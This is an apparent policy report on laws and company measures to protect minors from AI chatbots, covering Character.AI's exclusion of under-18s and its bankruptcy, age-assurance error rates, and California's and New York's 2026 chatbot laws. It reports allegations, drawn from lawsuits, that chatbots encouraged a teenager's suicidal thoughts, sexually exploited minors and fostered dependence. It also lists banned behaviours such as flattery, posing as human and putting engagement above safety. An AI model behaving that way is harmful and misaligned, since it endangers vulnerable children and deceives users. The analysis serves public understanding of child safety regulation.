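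When a flag sends an alert to a parent, a wrong one could expose something private about a teenager who was never in danger, and parents who get too many false alarms will learn to ignore them. A company can reduce false alarms by acting only on high-confidence flags, but then it will miss more teenagers who need help.

Looking for repeated flags partly resolves this dilemma. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless users each week and false alarms were independent, a given harmless user would have a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged three weeks in a row. False alarms are not independent in practice, since a student writing a novel about suicide may set off the detector every week, but repeated flags are still much stronger evidence than a single one. By the complaint's figures, ignoring every flag below 90% confidence would have discarded 94% of the flags in Adam Raine's conversations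 and still left 23.

### Deaths among users and deaths caused by the product

If a product has enough users, some will die by suicide whatever the product does. If the 10 million young users of the invented chatbot would have a suicide rate of 5 per 100,000 a year without it (a rate that is also invented), 500 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A count of 500 deaths therefore wouldn't show that the chatbot had caused any of them, even though many of those young people would have used it in their last weeks.

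The total would not show that the chatbot was harmless, either. If the product raised the risk by 5%, it would cause 25 deaths a year. But chance alone would move the expected 500 between about 456 and 544, so the extra deaths could not be detected from the total. If the chatbot instead prevented 25 deaths, that would be just as hard to detect, and prevented deaths don't lead to lawsuits.

A count of deaths among users needs to be compared with the rate among similar young people who did not use the product, but teenagers who don't use chatbots may be less distressed to begin with. A fairer test would introduce a safeguard in some regions before others and compare the change in hospital admissions for self-harm, which are more common than deaths. This would require millions of users and cooperation from hospitals and the company.

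The count is likely to be incomplete, because a chatbot company often cannot learn that a user has died unless the family finds the conversations and comes forward. Injured workers may also hide accidents from their employer, but the employer knows who works there.

California juries generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause. Evidence that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is relevant to OpenAI's defence but doesn't settle the case, since a product can make an existing danger worse. A jury can read what ChatGPT wrote to him in the transcripts and judge those replies without knowing the suicide rate among its other users, although the transcripts can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

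## Character.AI's exclusion of users under 18

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, two months before Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI was the smaller company, and AI characters were its whole business. Its policy meets a zero-harm target by excluding minors, which depends on the company knowing which of its users are children.

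Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021 and released its app in September 2022. Users create a character, such as a cartoon hero or a "therapist", and talk to it or publish it for others. In a 2023 interview quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Shazeer was asked why Google had not released its own chatbot. He cited "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and thought a start-up could move faster. This was a kind of acceptable-risk judgement, but he didn't state a level of risk or mention children.

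### The lawsuits and the first safeguards

Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

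A second case followed in Texas in December 2024. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother alleged that the chatbots subjected her son to months of sexual exploitation and manipulation, even though the family used parental controls, limited his screen time and kept him off social media. According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, the parents of a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide sued in Colorado in September 2025, and other suits concerned surviving children in Colorado and New York.

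The company first tried to make the product safer for teenagers. It promised stronger content filters, parental controls and notices about time spent on the app, as Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* recounts. But Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 the app relied entirely on the age users typed in, according to CompliancePoint's *Kentucky AG Sues AI Chatbot Company for Violating Privacy and Consumer Protection*. If so, a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have received the adult version, however safe the teenage version was.

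### The decision of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats within a month. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). The gradual reduction made sense because some teenagers were attached to the product. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if its content controls worked perfectly. A low violation rate would not have been an answer, because it does not measure dependence.

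Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Character.AI called its steps "more conservative than our peers", as quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

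The exclusion did not cover the whole app. Teenagers could still read their old conversations, and the company offered them other ways to use the characters, including videos and Stories, a feature for setting up scenarios between characters. The Kentucky complaint alleges that Stories has included explicit relationships and violence, and that children could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birthdate.

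Character.AI and Google settled with the families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths. Because the terms were not disclosed, other companies did not learn what such a failure costs. That same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI.

### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

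Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its revenue in August was $5.3 million, and it was losing $8–9 million a month, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

Character.AI's costs exceeded its income long before it excluded minors, so this evidence does not show that the exclusion ruined the company. In 2024, when minors could still chat freely, the company was already spending $13.8 million a month on computing. Monthly advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million in July 2025, before the exclusion, to $2.5 million in August 2026, although revenue might have grown faster with teenagers on the app.

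### What happens to the children's chats

In October, forty attorneys general told the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists their nine conditions for any buyer, including effective age checks.

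The first offer came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected its bid. It would have paid $10 million in cash for the platform and the chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Of these accounts, 2.1 million were registered to minors, and the agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell the data, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the terms. Oregon had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of personal data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The judge made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

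The terms announced on 2 December are better for children. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises not to transfer under-18s' accounts or their associated data to the buyer. Adults' chats will transfer so that the service can continue. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

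The promise covers only the minors whom Character.AI has identified. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the states' argument that after three years without adequate age checks, "significant under-18 user data was misclassified as adult data". The buyer would therefore receive the chats of a child who gave a false age as if they were an adult's. The states also asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the announcement refers to the accounts of under-18 users and does not mention people who have since turned 18, such as a user who was 16 in 2024.

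The buyer will also get the AI models. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Bryan Jones (2026) wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the underlying data. If the company trained the models on minors' chats, leaving out the minors' accounts would not remove what the models had learned.

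### How age assurance works

Companies have five main ways to establish or estimate a user's age.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The user types a birthdate | A child can lie in seconds |
| Behaviour | Software infers age from conversations, habits or linked accounts | A new account gives it little to go on, and it has to analyse private chats |
| Face | Software estimates age from a selfie | It is least useful close to the age limit |
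| Documents | The user submits official identification, often with a selfie to match | Some adults have none, and the copies are valuable to thieves |
| Operating system | The phone passes an age bracket to the app | The bracket may rest on what someone typed when setting up the phone |

Character.AI planned to combine several kinds of evidence of users' ages, including their conversations and information from connected social media accounts, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Companies often use a simple method to check everyone and ask for a selfie or a document only when the result is doubtful. Most adults therefore avoid the stronger check, but so does any child whom the first check wrongly clears.

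The clearest published error rates are for software that estimates age from faces. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the best software had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs, down from 4.3 in 2014. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, that average implies the following results.

| True age | Passes if the limit is an estimated 18 | Passes if the limit is an estimated 25 |
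|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

Admitting everyone whose estimated age is at least 18 lets through two in five 17-year-olds. Raising the cutoff to 25 stops nearly all of them, but nine in ten 20-year-olds then have to prove their age another way. Vendors report better results for teenagers. Yoti, a British company, reports an average error of a little over one year for ages 13 to 17, which would still let through about a quarter of 17-year-olds at a cutoff of 18. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) found face estimation 92% accurate for adults but considerably less reliable for people within two or three years of 16, Australia's minimum age for social media.

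For a chatbot, mistaking a 17-year-old for an adult matters less than mistaking a 12-year-old for one, because 12-year-olds are more vulnerable. They are also easier to detect, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the more serious mistakes happen.

### How many minors remain

According to Kentucky's figures, as quoted in the states' notice, Character.AI had 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, of which 2.1 million had a declared age under 18. If minors actually held 4 million accounts (an invented figure, treating each account as one active user), then 1.9 million minors had claimed to be adults. Blocking everyone with a declared age under 18 would remove the 2.1 million, but removing the other 1.9 million would depend on detecting them.

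| Share of the hidden minors missed | Minors still chatting |
|---|---|
| 100% (declared ages only) | 1,900,000 |
| 50% | 950,000 |
| 20% | 380,000 |
| 5% | 95,000 |

A detector that misses 20% of children would leave more of them on the platform than many cities have. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 17.6 million adults, 880,000 of them must show a document or lose access. Catching more children would mean wrongly flagging more adults. The company can see when those adults complain or cancel, but children who get through have good reason to keep quiet.

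### Do excluded minors stop?

An excluded teenager can give up chatbots, lie about their age or switch to another product. Many were unhappy about the exclusion, as Tom Jones describes in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, but the evidence from Character.AI does not show what they did next. The company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that the app had about 12 million monthly users. Earlier estimates exceeded 20 million, but the difference may not mean that many users left, because those estimates came from other sources and the court declaration does not make clear whether the 12 million were counted before or after the exclusion.

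Nearly half of teenagers still used a chatbot at least weekly when Common Sense Media surveyed them the following year. Some of Character.AI's former users may have moved to a general assistant with better safeguards, and others to a little-known companion app with no safeguards.

Whether exclusion reduces total harm depends on how many minors move to other apps and how dangerous those apps are. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 minors face 10 serious incidents a year on one app. The app excludes them and then reports zero incidents, but 300 of them switch to a rival. If the rival is twice as risky per user, those 300 face 6 incidents a year and total harm falls, but if it is four times as risky, they face 12 and total harm rises.

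Australia is testing exclusion on a larger scale, though for social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026, the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15. This process measure shows that the law made companies act, but not how many children lost all access, since a child could lose an account on one platform and open another under a false age.

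Downloads of less familiar apps also jumped around the start date. The online-safety regulator said in January that lasting use had not risen in the same way, a mildly reassuring sign that the risk had not simply moved to those apps. But chatbot users may be more willing to switch than social media users, because a companion chatbot is just as useful to a child whose friends don't use it.

### The GUARD Act

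The federal GUARD Act would make exclusion a legal duty. As introduced, the bipartisan bill would:

- require chatbot users to have accounts and companies to verify their ages, by official identification or another commercially reasonable method, with a typed birthdate not being enough
- ban companies from giving minors access to AI companions
- make chatbots disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes
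- create offences, with fines of up to $100,000, for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide

The bill was still before Congress in August 2026, when ITIF criticised its age checks. It would not let a company blame a child for entering a false birthday, which Character.AI's system allowed children to do for years. The duty would also bind a new owner if the company were sold, unlike a voluntary policy. But the ban covers only companions, which the bill defines as products intended to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A teenager can also form an attachment to a homework assistant, and companies would have a reason to describe their products as homework assistants.

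### Is exclusion the right answer?

Common Sense Media rated Character.AI an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers in April 2025 and, after testing three companion apps, concluded that nobody under 18 should use such products. Its testers posed as teenagers, so the results show what the apps could do, not how often they harmed anyone. Even so, the case for exclusion is strong where a product's main purpose is to sustain an emotional relationship. There is no agreed measure of dependence, so a regulator has no sound basis for a threshold, and filters that block sexual or violent messages leave the relationship in place.

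Exclusion is also a loss for teenagers who used the characters harmlessly, to write stories or practise difficult conversations. Losing companion chatbots probably matters less than losing general ones would, because other tools can help with a story.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a company can't identify minors without also checking adults. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' official ID, some of them submitted to appeal age decisions. Deleting documents immediately after a check reduces this risk. Estimating age from behaviour avoids documents but requires software to analyse private conversations, and some Character.AI users' conversations were about self-harm and eating disorders.

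The last objection is that once minors are officially absent, a company has little commercial reason to study how its chatbot treats a 15-year-old. Character.AI's Stories shows that a company may still want teenage customers and design a narrower product for them. Whether it also protects those who evade the age check depends largely on whether it remains liable when they are harmed. Liability gives it a reason to keep some safeguards on for everyone, including crisis referrals and a ban on encouraging self-harm, which adults need as well.

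## California's and New York's chatbot laws

Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary, so a new owner could drop them. Limits on chatbots have since become legally required in California and New York. California's September 2026 law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour by their chatbots. New York's October 2026 law bans a list of features for minors.

California's legislature had passed a much stricter standard the year before, and the governor vetoed it.

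| California text | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (2025) | Companion chatbots for children must be "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 243 (2025) | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and "reasonable measures" against sexual content for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Ballot measure (2026) | Age assurance, limits on chatbots for minors, and safety audits | Its sponsors abandoned it |
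| SB 1119, July 2026 draft | "Measures that prevent" listed behaviour | Legislators softened it |
| SB 1119, final text | "Reasonable measures to prevent" listed behaviour | Became law on 10 September 2026 |

### The veto of a near-zero standard

AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have stopped companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. This included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, holding sexually explicit conversations, and putting agreement with the child ahead of facts or safety. The bill set a zero-harm standard, because a chatbot foreseeably capable of any of this behaviour would have failed the test, however rarely the behaviour occurred and however hard the company had tried to prevent it.

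The hypothetical chatbot with 10 million users under 18 would fail this test. It produces one prohibited output per 10 million conversations, so its maker can foresee about 50 such outputs next month. Even if engineers made it a thousand times safer, the maker would still expect one every 20 months. Tests that found no failures would not help much, because they can limit how high the failure rate might be but can't show that it is zero. A company might have argued that "foreseeably" covered only likely behaviour, but no court had the chance to decide.

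Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and can't do so if the law bars them from using it. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on pressure from the technology industry and said that children urgently needed protection from dangerous companion chatbots. Supporters also said that the bill would not have restricted safe chatbots. That is a weak reply to Newsom, because no company could have proved that a chatbot built on a current language model met the bill's standard of safety.

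Supporters of AB 1064 have a better argument in its definition of a companion, which covered chatbots that remembered their users, asked unprompted questions about feelings and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could have switched off one of those features for children and continued to offer them a general assistant. The bill would probably have ended companion chatbots for minors in California without necessarily ending their use of AI.

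### SB 243 and its count of referrals

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed SB 243, a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla. Its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. A company may not run a companion chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users in danger to a crisis service.

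The law adds duties towards users the company knows are minors. According to the copy published by the law firm Sidley, the company must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to ZwillGen, another law firm.

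SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol, so a single bad output about self-harm isn't automatically a breach. A long run of them would be evidence that the operator wasn't following its protocol.

From 1 July 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous year. This count is a process measure and is hard to interpret.

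In a hypothetical example, two chatbots each have a million users, 1,500 of them at risk. The first has a detector that catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so it makes about 2,350 referrals. The second has a worse detector, which catches 50% and wrongly flags 1%, so it makes about 10,700. An official comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that the second company takes more care or that its users are in more danger. The count would be more useful if companies also had to report how many users they have and how often their detectors miss someone.

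### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on the same issue, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 they combined the two. The joint measure would have required companies to use age assurance and undergo independent safety audits, and it would have restricted advertising aimed at children.

The alliance was odd because Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable" for teenagers' mental-health support two months earlier, and OpenAI was defending the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI had technical knowledge the drafters needed, but it also had an interest in rules it could easily meet. The two sponsors abandoned the measure before it reached voters, and the work moved to the legislature.

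SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Bauer-Kahan and Senator Steve Padilla, who had written the two 2025 bills, wrote it with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, describes overwhelming support from both parties.

### How the wording of SB 1119 changed

The July 2026 version of the bill required companies to take "measures that prevent" a list of harmful behaviours. Under a literal reading, a company failed this requirement if its chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm even once, so each of the hypothetical chatbot's 50 monthly outputs could have been a breach. The final text requires "reasonable measures to prevent" the behaviours, so a court has to examine what the company did as well as what the chatbot produced.

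Legislators also added a duty to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, and then removed it. The duty is absent from the chaptered text, the version filed as law, though some press accounts still describe it as part of the law. CalMatters (2026) publishes the chaptered text with the official summaries of earlier drafts.

The deleted duty was the bill's only general limit on residual risk, and the final law has no equivalent. Under that duty, a court could have found a chatbot too dangerous for children even if its maker had taken every reasonable precaution. Britain's safety regulator applies a similar limit when it treats some risks as unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing them.

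The same summaries show several other changes.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yearly, including how likely harm to children was | Before each new or substantially changed chatbot, with a summary of any test results |
| Audit reports | Every report went to the attorney general | The attorney general gets a summary and can request the full report "for cause" |
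| Information for the public | A yearly report by the attorney general | A high-level summary on the company's website |
| Lawsuits by harmed children | Punitive damages available | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive ones |

The change to the risk assessment matters most for anyone who wants a threshold, because an estimate of the likelihood of harm can be compared with a limit, while a summary of test results may contain no such estimate. The change has some merit, though, because nobody can yet count the harms well enough to estimate their likelihood with much confidence, and a legal duty to produce a number might have led companies to invent a flattering one.

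### What companies must do in California

Most of SB 1119's duties begin on 1 July 2027. Before releasing a chatbot that children may use, a company must write a risk assessment that summarises its test results for each type of harm and explains its methods. It must also cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not doing other tests. This is sensible because a company with access to real conversations can design much better tests.

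The company must then take steps that "reasonably mitigate" any foreseeable risk it has found. Levy (2026), in the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, writes that companies must show how they tried to eliminate the risks, but the law's wording is weaker. The law sets no acceptable violation rate, so a company's reported failure rate, whether one in 10 million conversations or one in a hundred, would not settle whether its chatbot could go on sale. By contrast, American rules on medicine bottles specify how many children out of 200 may get a package open.

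Under the definition of harm, psychological harm counts only if it is severe and a company could foresee it in "a reasonable child". The definition may therefore exclude cases where a chatbot worsens a teenager's existing depression but would not have affected most teenagers. Self-harm is easier to bring within the law because it is physical harm, which the company only has to be able to reasonably foresee.

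SB 1119 lists 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging a child from talking to an appropriate adult, and giving praise "disproportionate to the context". The law expressly lets chatbots give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which reduces the risk that cautious companies will block it.

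The law's firmest numbers are its default limits on a child's chat time, which are one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these limits. Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default, with some flexibility on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds. These rules reduce how often a child is exposed to a risk without making each conversation safer. They would barely affect a child who has 50 short conversations a month. They matter for the heaviest users, who may be the ones forming an attachment, but the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a child can continue on another's.

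If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line or alert a linked parent, unless alerting the parent would put the child at serious risk. After such an alert, or if the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Families would then have evidence to show a court. But the duty depends on what the company knows, and it may never hear of a death.

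### Audits, exclusion and a gap

A company must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. The auditor checks whether the company has adopted policies that comply with the law and has followed them. The audit report must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. The auditor can therefore question weak evidence, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate for the chatbot.

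The company chooses and pays the auditor. The statute sets rules on auditors' independence, such as a ban on payments that depend on the result, and requires the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. These provisions apply only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, is not in force by 1 January 2027.

Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption helps address a complaint by the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, that the bill imposed disproportionate costs on small companies (California Assembly committee analysis, July 2026). But Character.AI, with revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026, would have been far below the limit. Many specialised companion apps probably are too, so the audits will mostly cover large companies with general assistants.

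Under SB 1119, a company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of these duties. It must determine its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it needs no risk assessment or audit. This gives companies a reason to exclude minors, particularly if few of their customers are young. A company can also skip age checks by giving every user the protections meant for children.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's separate duties towards known minors because the new law has its own rules on the same subjects. The bill does not delay the deletion, and new California laws normally take effect on 1 January. The three-hour reminders and the rule on sexual content therefore appear to lapse six months before their replacements take effect. The protocol on suicide and self-harm stays in force throughout.

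### Penalties and lawsuits in California

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The listed penalties don't cover violations that were neither negligent nor intentional. A child who suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or listed behaviour can also sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

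As with Britain's ALARP test, compliance with the rules depends on what a company could reasonably have done. But the rules don't put the burden of proof on the company, so the family or the prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove that its measures were unreasonable. The company holds most of the evidence about those measures, though risk assessments and preserved conversations should make the case easier to prove if the family can obtain them. Families also keep their existing rights, so compliance with SB 1119 would not automatically defeat a claim like the Raines'.

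According to the same analysis, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive and burdensome, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that it overlapped with SB 243. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego thought the approach too weak, according to the California Assembly's analysis of AB 2023, a twin bill. Much of the final wording favours industry, but the time limits and the right to sue remain.

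### New York's twelve features

New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires notices and safeguards and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A new law, S9051B, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul on 28 October 2026, goes further by banning the provision of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. It defines these as design features that do any of twelve things "at any point" during an interaction.

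Several of the twelve prohibitions in the New York bill concern dangerous content (New York State Senate, 2026). A chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, produce sexually explicit material, or encourage a child to keep secrets or avoid seeking help. It also may not put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails, a prohibition that closely follows one in California's vetoed AB 1064.

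The other features concern how a chatbot relates to the child. It may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, or deceive minors about being a machine
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child, or authority over them
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when the child asks
- flatter the child
- raise the child's emotions unprompted
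- use health or personal information that the child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session

The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill text, about nine weeks after the signing. Levy gives the same date, as does LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, which notes how little time companies have to prepare. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June instead, and warns that the governor's approval memo could change the date. New York's legislature sometimes amends a law soon after the governor signs it.

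| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour | No features of twelve kinds |
| Flattery | A problem if out of proportion | Prohibited |
| Memory | Off unless a parent allows it, with an exception for safety | No use of older personal information |
| Evidence the company must produce | Risk assessments and, for large companies, audits | None |
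| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |

New York's law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. It exempts some tools, such as customer-service and research assistants, if they can't respond on other subjects. The law therefore seems to cover a general assistant like ChatGPT, although no court or regulator has confirmed this.

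### Where New York tolerates some risk

The prohibition is not absolute, because it depends on what the company knows about the user's age. A company may give the listed features only to users it has determined, using a permitted method, are not minors. Anyone it has not checked, including adults, must get the restricted version. However, a user counts as a minor only if the company has "actual knowledge" that they are under 18. If a proper age check mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the company can legally give the child all twelve features, at least until the child reveals their age.

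The age check must "reasonably guard against circumvention", and a company may not accept a user's own word that they are an adult. In the version of the running example where one child in ten gets past the check, a million children remain on the service. If the check was reasonable, what the chatbot told them would not violate New York's law. The zero target applies to what known minors see, and the law sets no numerical limit on how many minors may go unrecognised.

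As in California, a company can avoid checking ages and collecting identity documents by removing the listed features for all users. This gives companies an incentive to make the product safer for adults too.

### Objections and answers in New York

Business groups objected first to the law's breadth. The Business Council of New York State (2026) called the bill fundamentally flawed and argued that it imposed strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on conduct that deceived nobody. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the council predicted that the bill would in effect ban minors from tools that are becoming essential. According to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, thinks companies may have to restrict tutoring and coding assistants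 and also raises free-speech concerns.

Supporters answer that the law targets features and leaves children free to use chatbots without them. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) presents the bill in these terms. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reports that more than 20 organisations and over 300 mental-health practitioners in New York endorsed the bill, and stresses that the industry did not write it. The supporters' answer is convincing for romantic role-play, since a chatbot can teach a child algebra without it.

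It works less well for some ordinary teaching. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson suggests that it is a human character, and one that tells a pupil which of two opening paragraphs it prefers offers a personal opinion. A single-subject tutor might qualify for the exemption for research tools, but an assistant that also answers other questions would not.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted the law to cover only children under 13, contrasting a 16-year-old doing research for school with a 7-year-old playing video games (CCIA, 2026). New York's rules ignore this real difference by treating all minors alike. But the proposed limit would have removed protection from teenagers, the age group in the best-known cases. Adam Raine was 16, and Megan Garcia's son was 14.

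The trade groups also complained that New York had not waited to see how its 2025 AI companion law worked. The state had less than a year of experience with that law when Hochul signed the new one, so the criticism is fair if the old law was likely to prevent the same harms. But the old law mostly requires notices and safeguards, and a notice may do little for a child who has become attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is a machine.

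Legislators did concede on private lawsuits. An earlier draft would have let users sue and seek punitive damages, which the Business Council said would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The final version leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can also ask a court to make a company destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Any contract term that shifts liability to the user is void, so a company could not rely on its terms of use to blame a child for a violation.

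### The rule on memory

The most troubling objection, which Brinsa reports, is that the law may bar a chatbot from using information from earlier conversations to warn a child. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts.

The same problem could arise with suicide. A teenager might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday, then on Wednesday ask a question that would seem harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the earlier conversation. The Raines' complaint relies heavily on warning signs that built up in this way over months. Yet New York's rule covers information about a user's mental health from any previous session and has no safety exception. A company could argue that a separate monitoring system is not a feature of the chatbot, but using one to protect a child would still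 carry legal risk.

California avoided this problem. Its law also turns off memory by default but exempts "information necessary to ensure the child's safety." New York's attorney general can make rules under the state's law and could try to resolve the conflict that way, though an amendment would be more secure. Without one, a rule meant to prevent emotional dependence could make it harder to notice a child in danger, which would be a serious case of risk transfer.

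### One bad output in 10 million conversations

Under California's law, one prohibited output in 10 million conversations is probably not a breach by itself, and such a low rate would help the company show that its measures were reasonable. The company could still be in breach if its engineers had known of a cheap fix that would have prevented most of the outputs and had not used it. In the running example, six children a year suffer serious harm, and each family would have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable measures.

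New York's law has no reasonable-effort test for outputs, so the same output could be a breach even if the company had done everything possible and the child came to no harm. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected output is enough. The company could plausibly argue that a rare malfunction is not a "design feature" and that "at any point" means only that the rule covers all of a long conversation. The attorney general could plausibly reply that the definition requires neither a minimum frequency nor intent.

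If the output is a breach, the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. It prohibits providing an unsafe feature to a user, so violations can be counted in at least three ways. The table applies each one to the invented chatbot, assuming all its users live in New York.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty feature | 1 | $25,000 |
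| Each prohibited output | 50 a month | $1.25 million a month |
| Each minor who had access to the feature | 10 million | $250 billion |

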